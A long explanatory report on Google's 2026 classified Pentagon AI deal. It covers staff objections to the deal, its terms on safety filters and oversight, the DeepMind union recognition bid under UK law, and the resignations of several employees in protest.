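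The signers objected to "inhumane or extremely harmful" uses, including lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Newswav's *Google employees urge CEO to reject 'inhumane' classified military AI use*. Their central argument was that Google could not monitor or limit how the military used its tools on classified networks, which are cut off from the public internet, The Next Web reported. They concluded that refusing all classified work was "the only way to guarantee that Google does not become associated with such harms". They also asked Google to disclose its current Pentagon contracts and create a standing ethics board that included employees, according to Quartz (2026).

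The argument is sound if the aim is a guarantee, because a company cannot be certain that a customer keeps to agreed limits without seeing what the customer does. But refusal also rules out harmless secret work, such as logistics, and the Pentagon can still buy AI from Google's rivals. The signers' wording partly allows for the problem of rivals, since they wanted to keep Google from being associated with the harm, whether or not someone else caused it.

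A contract could also reduce the risk without removing it. Turner proposed requiring human control over each use of force, banning AI profiling of people not already under investigation, and having a neutral auditor check compliance with the rules on force. An auditor with a security clearance could examine uses that most of Google's staff could not see. Turner signed the April letter even though he did not think "no classified contracts" was the right line, because he preferred it to no line. He also conceded that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal. If so, Google's practical choice was to refuse or to accept uses it could not check.

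Google's reviewers had warned that the company would see little of what Israel did under Nimbus, which covers unclassified military work. Anyone who accepts the signers' argument about classified networks therefore has a similar reason to object to a commercial cloud contract that gives Google little ability to monitor or restrict its customer.

### The Pentagon deal and Google's defence

Google signed the classified deal at 4 p.m. on the day the letter came out, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). The deal amended Google's existing Pentagon contract. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported the terms the next day. Turner says he learned of the deal late at night through a group chat and that Google never announced it to staff.

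The deal lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agreed that the AI is not meant for mass surveillance within the United States or for autonomous weapons, including the choice of targets, "without appropriate human oversight and control", and that the Pentagon should not use it in these ways. Google has no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust the AI's safety settings and filters when the government asks. These details come from passages of The Information's report that Turner reproduces. The contract was not public in September 2026, when The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release Google's classified-network documents.

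Experts told Fortune that the wording on surveillance and weapons places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. It covers only domestic surveillance and allows autonomous weapons with "appropriate" human oversight. The word "lawful" also adds less protection than it may seem to. Legal experts say US authorities can buy people's data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which could amount to mass surveillance without breaking current law.

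The duty to adjust filters may matter most because, on a network that Google cannot monitor, a model's built-in refusals are one of the few limits that would still work. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Fortune that if such a safeguard stopped the government from doing something lawful, Google would have to remove it. He thought OpenAI's contract gave a firmer guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance and appeared to have no similar duty to change filters. But OpenAI had published only part of its contract, and he warned that other parts might undermine the guarantee.

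Google spokesperson Jenn Crider defended the deal, saying the company was proud to be part of "a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* reported that she said Google still supported a "consensus" against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told CNBC that AI was saving the department thousands of hours of work a week.

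*Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, answered employees in a memo on 28 April. Fortune, which did not name the memo's author, reported that Google told staff it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to. The DeepMind researcher complained that the memo did not explicitly acknowledge the new agreement.

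Google also stressed that it was providing commercial models on "industry-standard" terms through an API, a connection that lets a customer's software send requests to the AI. Turner considers this misleading because people may assume that the requests go to Google, which could check them for misuse. He guesses that Google instead installs the models on secure government servers with no link back to the company, which would fit the isolation that classified networks require. The terms may well be standard, since OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar ones, but that does not address the letter's argument about uses that Google cannot see.

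There is better evidence that Google still turns down some military work on ethical grounds. On 11 February 2026 it told the Pentagon that it was leaving a $100 million contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. Google had submitted a proposal a few weeks earlier and was among the successful entrants. Records seen by Bloomberg indicate that the decision followed an internal ethics review, although Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing" (Bloomberg, *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing*, 2026). A spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on work "where our models are most effective" (BGR, *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*).

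The withdrawal suggests that Google's reviewers can stop a project even without the weapons pledge. But they had a description of the drone project to review. Under the classified deal, the government does not have to submit each new use for Google's approval, so the reviewers may never learn of a use they would reject. Google also gave a different official reason for leaving the contest, which avoided setting a public precedent that staff could cite.

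### Why staff had less leverage than in 2018

The April 2026 letter had far fewer signatures than the successful petition against Project Maven, and Google had signed the new deal by the end of the day the letter came out. The DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues knew nothing of the deal, and some had not heard of the letter, because the company had said so little about the contract.

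Organising inside Google had also become harder. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said the company responded to that protest by cracking down on internal communication, closing many mailing lists and its internal social network. She added that layoffs had weakened technology workers' position generally, and that companies wanted to move money into AI, which they thought might replace some engineers.

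The market had also changed since 2018, when Google could leave Maven without the Pentagon threatening the rest of its business. By April 2026 Google had seen what happened to Anthropic, and several competitors had accepted the terms that Google's employees wanted it to refuse. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, EconoTimes reported in *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*.

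Turner had concluded early in the year that a petition or even the resignation of 100 research engineers would not change Pichai's mind. He thought a few people who were hard to replace might, so he concentrated on Dean. The strategy failed to stop the deal, but the employees had some influence. The New York Times reported in March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven, and that a court brief signed by Dean and others had added to their concerns. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune now hoped to use "the little leverage that exists" to win at least a commitment to more transparency.

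## The DeepMind union bid and the resignations of 2026

Employees at DeepMind's London office began organising a union in February 2025, when Google removed the weapons pledge. The Financial Times reported on the effort that April. In *Google DeepMind Unionization Talks Are Off to a Rocky Start* (Khalili, 2026), one employee said the old principles "were a big part of why I joined DeepMind". The staff letters had not stopped the contracts, and some employees hoped a union would give them more power. In *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a researcher said staff could regain leverage through "a seat at the table", perhaps in ethics reviews or on Alphabet's board.

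The two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, were also campaigning among Google's other UK staff over more ordinary grievances. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* cited the mass layoffs of 2023, continuing reorganisations, pay and disciplinary procedures. In November 2025 the unions' application concerning Google UK appeared in *CAC Outcome* (2025), from the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that rules on union recognition when the employer does not agree to it. In May 2026 Google still recognised no union in Britain.

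### The request and the failed talks

On 5 May 2026, about a week after Google signed its classified deal with the Pentagon, the CWU and Unite announced that they had asked Google to recognise them at DeepMind. Recognition would mean that Google accepts the unions as negotiators for about 1,000 workers tied to the London office.

The employees wanted Google to end the use of its AI by Israel and the US military, restore the weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). The CWU said the wider campaign included protests and "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini.

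The CWU polled its own members at DeepMind, and 98% of them backed the union bid. Google pointed out that there had been no vote of all staff, so some headlines were misleading when they said that DeepMind's workers had voted to unionise. People who join a union usually want it to represent them, so the result is weak evidence of what colleagues who had not joined wanted.

Google turned down the request on 20 May. A spokesperson said it had declined "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", but offered to meet through Acas, the public body that mediates between employers and unions (Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026)). The offer gave the two sides 20 working days to negotiate, which they could extend (Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026)). The CWU welcomed the offer, and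 had a practical reason to accept it because a union that rejects an employer's timely proposal to involve Acas cannot take its case to the CAC.

The first meeting took place on 1 July, six weeks after Google's offer. DeepMind sent human resources staff but no senior leaders. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology workers, called it "a time-wasting exercise" and said the talks had stalled. DeepMind denied this. Its spokesperson said that the right people had attended and that the two sides had agreed how to take the first step, defining whom the unions wanted to represent.

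At the meeting, an employee read a letter from colleagues who supported the union. They accused Google of closing or restricting internal chat groups, preventing staff from replying to company-wide messages about the union, and reprimanding people who tried to get around the restrictions. Several people told Khalili that human resources staff interrupted the reading twice. DeepMind said employees had other channels for discussing their views.

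Both descriptions of the meeting could be accurate. The law requires the parties to settle which workers the union would represent, and human resources staff can do that. But they probably lacked the authority to promise anything about military contracts, the subject the employees most wanted to discuss.

On 12 November the unions applied to the CAC. WIRED saw the application, and Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026) summarises WIRED's report. The application covers roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles. Chadfield said management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and had listened to employees on both sides of the question. The organisers, who expected a ballot in the coming months, emailed all UK staff the same day to ask them to vote in it.

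By early December, no CAC decision or ballot date had become public. On 1 December, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) still described the vote as upcoming and put the number of employees at 1,200.

### How the CAC decides

The Employment Rights Act 2025 made recognition easier to win. Some of its changes took effect on 6 April 2026, and the CAC's guidance, *Statutory Recognition*, sets out the full procedure for applications received from 30 October, including DeepMind's. The procedure works as follows for a bargaining unit (the group for whom the union would negotiate) of 1,000 workers.

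1. The unions send the employer a written request. The employer has 10 working days to reply. If it refuses but is willing to negotiate, the two sides have another 20 working days.
2. If they reach no agreement, the unions can apply to the CAC. A three-person panel normally has 10 working days to decide whether to accept the application. At least 10% of the unit must belong to the unions, so they need 100 members. Before April 2026 they also had to show, for instance with a petition, that most of the 1,000 were likely to support recognition.
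3. If the two sides disagree about who belongs in the unit, the CAC gives them 20 working days to settle it and then has 10 to decide. It must give priority to effective management, and it also considers whether the unit would be small and fragmented. If it enlarged the unit to 1,500 workers, the unions would need 150 members.
4. If the unions have at least 501 members in the unit of 1,000, the CAC normally recognises them without a ballot. It must still hold one if it thinks this would help industrial relations, or if it has good reason to doubt that the members want the union to bargain for them.
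5. Otherwise the workers vote in a secret ballot, and a simple majority of the votes cast decides it. If 400 people vote, 201 votes in favour are enough. Under the old rules the unions also needed the support of 40% of the whole unit, so they would have needed 400 votes in favour.
6. If the unions win, they and the employer have 30 working days to agree on how they will bargain. If they cannot agree even with the CAC's help, it imposes a procedure that a court can enforce. If the unions lose the ballot, they cannot apply again for the same group for three years.

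*New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*, a government notice, confirms that the majority-support test and the 40% rule no longer apply. The DeepMind organisers have set a higher target than the law requires. They hope more than half of the office will vote and most of those voters will say yes. A narrow win on a low turnout would give them the same legal rights, but Google could more easily argue that the union did not speak for its staff.

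The rules from 30 October also help unions reach workers earlier. Once the CAC accepts an application, the unions can ask for access to the workplace and can pay an independent person to send material to workers' homes. The employer may not threaten or dismiss workers to influence the outcome, and the unions may not use undue influence either.

Separately, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, and that Google agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices, including King's Cross.

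The CAC counts only people who were in the unit on the day it received the application, so later hires can neither dilute the unions' support nor add to it. But anyone who leaves the company before the ballot can no longer vote, so the unions lose a vote each time a supporter resigns in protest.

The panel's normal period for accepting the DeepMind application ended on 26 November, though it can extend the deadline. If every later stage took its full standard time, the ballot would be held around late February 2027. The process could take much longer. The CWU applied in May 2025 to represent staff at an Apple shop in Cambridge, and the case ended only on 1 June 2026, when the CAC ruled against recognition (Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026)).

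The two sides can still agree on recognition themselves before a ballot. In the year to March 2026, the Central Arbitration Committee received 76 applications for recognition. It recognised unions without a ballot in 16 cases and held 11 ballots, while employers and unions reached 19 voluntary agreements, according to its *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026).

### Whether a union could bargain over military contracts

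Even if the unions win, the law would require Google to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, though the two sides could agree to add other subjects. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind has cited this limit to argue that employees cannot use the process to negotiate over which contracts and technologies they work on.

Google is right on the legal point, because none of the staff's four demands falls within the compulsory subjects. The unions' own campaign material reflects this limit. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asked staff to support bargaining over "Pay, Hours & Holidays" and did not mention military work.

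Recognition also gives a union rights to information and consultation. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that employers must inform and, where appropriate, consult a recognised union about collective redundancies and transfers of staff to another business. If the union asks, they must do the same for health and safety, training and, since October 2026, equality. A union can also ask the CAC to order an employer to disclose information the union needs for bargaining. But if the bargaining covers only pay, hours and holidays, the union probably can't use this right to obtain the terms of a Pentagon contract.

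The workers respond that Google might agree to bargain over more than the law requires if refusing hurt the company enough. The researcher who spoke to Nolan said staff leverage had always come from "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough". Steinhorn, who is sympathetic to the organisers, reports that DeepMind worries about losing researchers and has not made layoffs in years. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who helped with the union effort before resigning in October 2026, told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes" because their systems need constant maintenance, but that a strike was not close.

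How well this would work depends on how easily DeepMind can replace the people who object. A current employee told the BBC that many motivated staff might leave, but that there was "a pipeline of people" at the start of their careers who could take their jobs. Turner had likewise concluded that only a few hard-to-replace people could sway Google. If they are right, a union of ordinary researchers has less leverage than its supporters think. Researchers who are hard to replace can already threaten to leave without a recognised union. Recognition would add an organisation that could coordinate them and meet management regularly.

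Of the four demands, the right to refuse work is probably the easiest for Google to accept, because Google could grant it without cancelling a contract. It might not change what the military receives, since Google could give the work to someone else. The right would slow a project only if enough people with rare skills used it.

Google has no legal duty to accept the other demands, and giving up US and Israeli military customers would cost it far more. A ballot win could still matter politically, because it would be the first vote by a large group of DeepMind staff. But they would be voting on whether the union should bargain for them, and some might vote yes because of pay or job security.

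### Turner's attempts to stop the Pentagon deal

Some of the employees who objected most strongly resigned without waiting for a union. Turner left on 9 June 2026, six weeks after Google signed the deal. He had begun objecting in January to Google's work for a different customer, the US Department of Homeland Security, whose officers had shot dead two people. He emailed the chief executives of Google, Google Cloud and DeepMind, asking them to stop supporting the department's immigration enforcement. He wrote in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that none of them replied.

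He turned his attention to the military in February, when the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits. More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart to a message he posted in a DeepMind discussion channel, and he privately asked such supporters to sign his petition to Jeff Dean. He also urged Google's lawyers to back Anthropic in court. Microsoft did, but Google did not. Senior managers kept telling him that Google would never accept an "all lawful use" deal. He wrote a memo explaining why he thought it would, but did not persuade them.

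Turner appealed to Dean in particular because in 2018 Dean, Hassabis and DeepMind itself had signed a public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thought the pledge obliged Dean to leave if Google signed an unrestricted deal, and that Pichai would concede a lot to keep him. Several other senior employees indicated that they would support Dean if he confronted Pichai.

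Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and proposed that Dean lead a new review body for military contracts. The body would have had seven senior members, two of them from Google Cloud. It could only have given advice, but a yearly report to all AI staff would have listed every time Google overrode it. Dean did not take up the idea.

Turner then sent Hassabis a proposal that included the review body. Junior policy staff told Turner he would not hear back for months. He offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions, but the staff's superiors did not reply.

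Turner believes that Dean could have stopped the deal but probably never threatened to leave, because Turner would have expected such a threat to win at least some binding limits. This inference is weak, since Pichai might have refused, or the Pentagon might have rejected any limits, as Turner thinks it would have rejected his own proposal. Dean left Google that summer to found a company with three colleagues. Turner noted that no public information connected the departure to the Pentagon deal, but he thought Dean had honoured his pledge by leaving.

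Turner wrote of his resignation, "Once Google signed the Pentagon deal, I just couldn't do any more work." He concluded that society should not depend on well-meaning people to resist pressure, and called for binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation.

### The other resignations

René Mayrhofer, a Google director who worked on Android security, also left in June. In a letter to colleagues he called his decision "unavoidable", and he said Google's management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026). He did not work at DeepMind, so his departure shows that anger at the military contracts extended beyond the lab.

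In October the BBC spoke to several workers who had recently resigned from DeepMind or were about to leave over its military contracts. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes the BBC's report at length. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher who left that month, objected mainly to weak oversight. He said Google seemed to have no right to control or veto the Pentagon's use of its AI and little ability to see how it was used. He also doubted that Google's governance was good enough for the company to develop superintelligence safely.

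Liguori's objection went further. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on AI for routing power through electricity grids. She began to question her job as she learned about Project Nimbus. In April, the day after news of the Pentagon deal, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). She told the BBC that Google's push into military AI made her "ashamed to work at Google".

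In her farewell letter, Liguori urged colleagues to "stay human". She wrote that she no longer expected DeepMind's technology to benefit society overall, and that racing to deploy AI agents in present conditions was "a terrible idea". Google might have kept someone with Kirsch's concerns by securing a right to inspect and veto military uses, but that would hardly have satisfied Liguori, who objected to the work itself and to the direction of the technology.

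Google gave the BBC its usual statement that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process. The statement does not address Kirsch's complaint about what Google can see and control after it signs a contract.

It is not known how many people left because of military work. One anonymous employee told the BBC that "a lot of people" with strong feelings about DeepMind's ethics had gone, while others doubted they could change such a large company. DeepMind was also losing staff for other reasons, so its total departures do not show how many people left in protest. Fortune (2026) described delayed models and the exits of prominent researchers alongside the dispute over defence contracts.

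### The lifelong ban on disparagement

When Liguori resigned, she also made public DeepMind's employment agreement for researchers. Steinhorn reported that it contains a non-disparagement clause barring them for life from sharing negative opinions about DeepMind. Liguori said she had found no other leading AI laboratory with such a restrictive clause, though that rests on her own research.

She spoke out anyway, arguing that "talking about facts is not criticizing". Other employees told the BBC that their contracts made them afraid to discuss AI safety or military uses publicly. That fear may help explain why so many people quoted about the union are anonymous, and public resignations could therefore understate the discontent.

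Google told the BBC that it had dedicated channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation. Neither point addresses a ban on public criticism by former employees. According to Steinhorn, by 1 December the company was looking to amend existing contracts to deal with the lifelong clause. She attributed this to Liguori's campaign, and current employees told her the bad publicity might also have made management more cautious about opposing the union.
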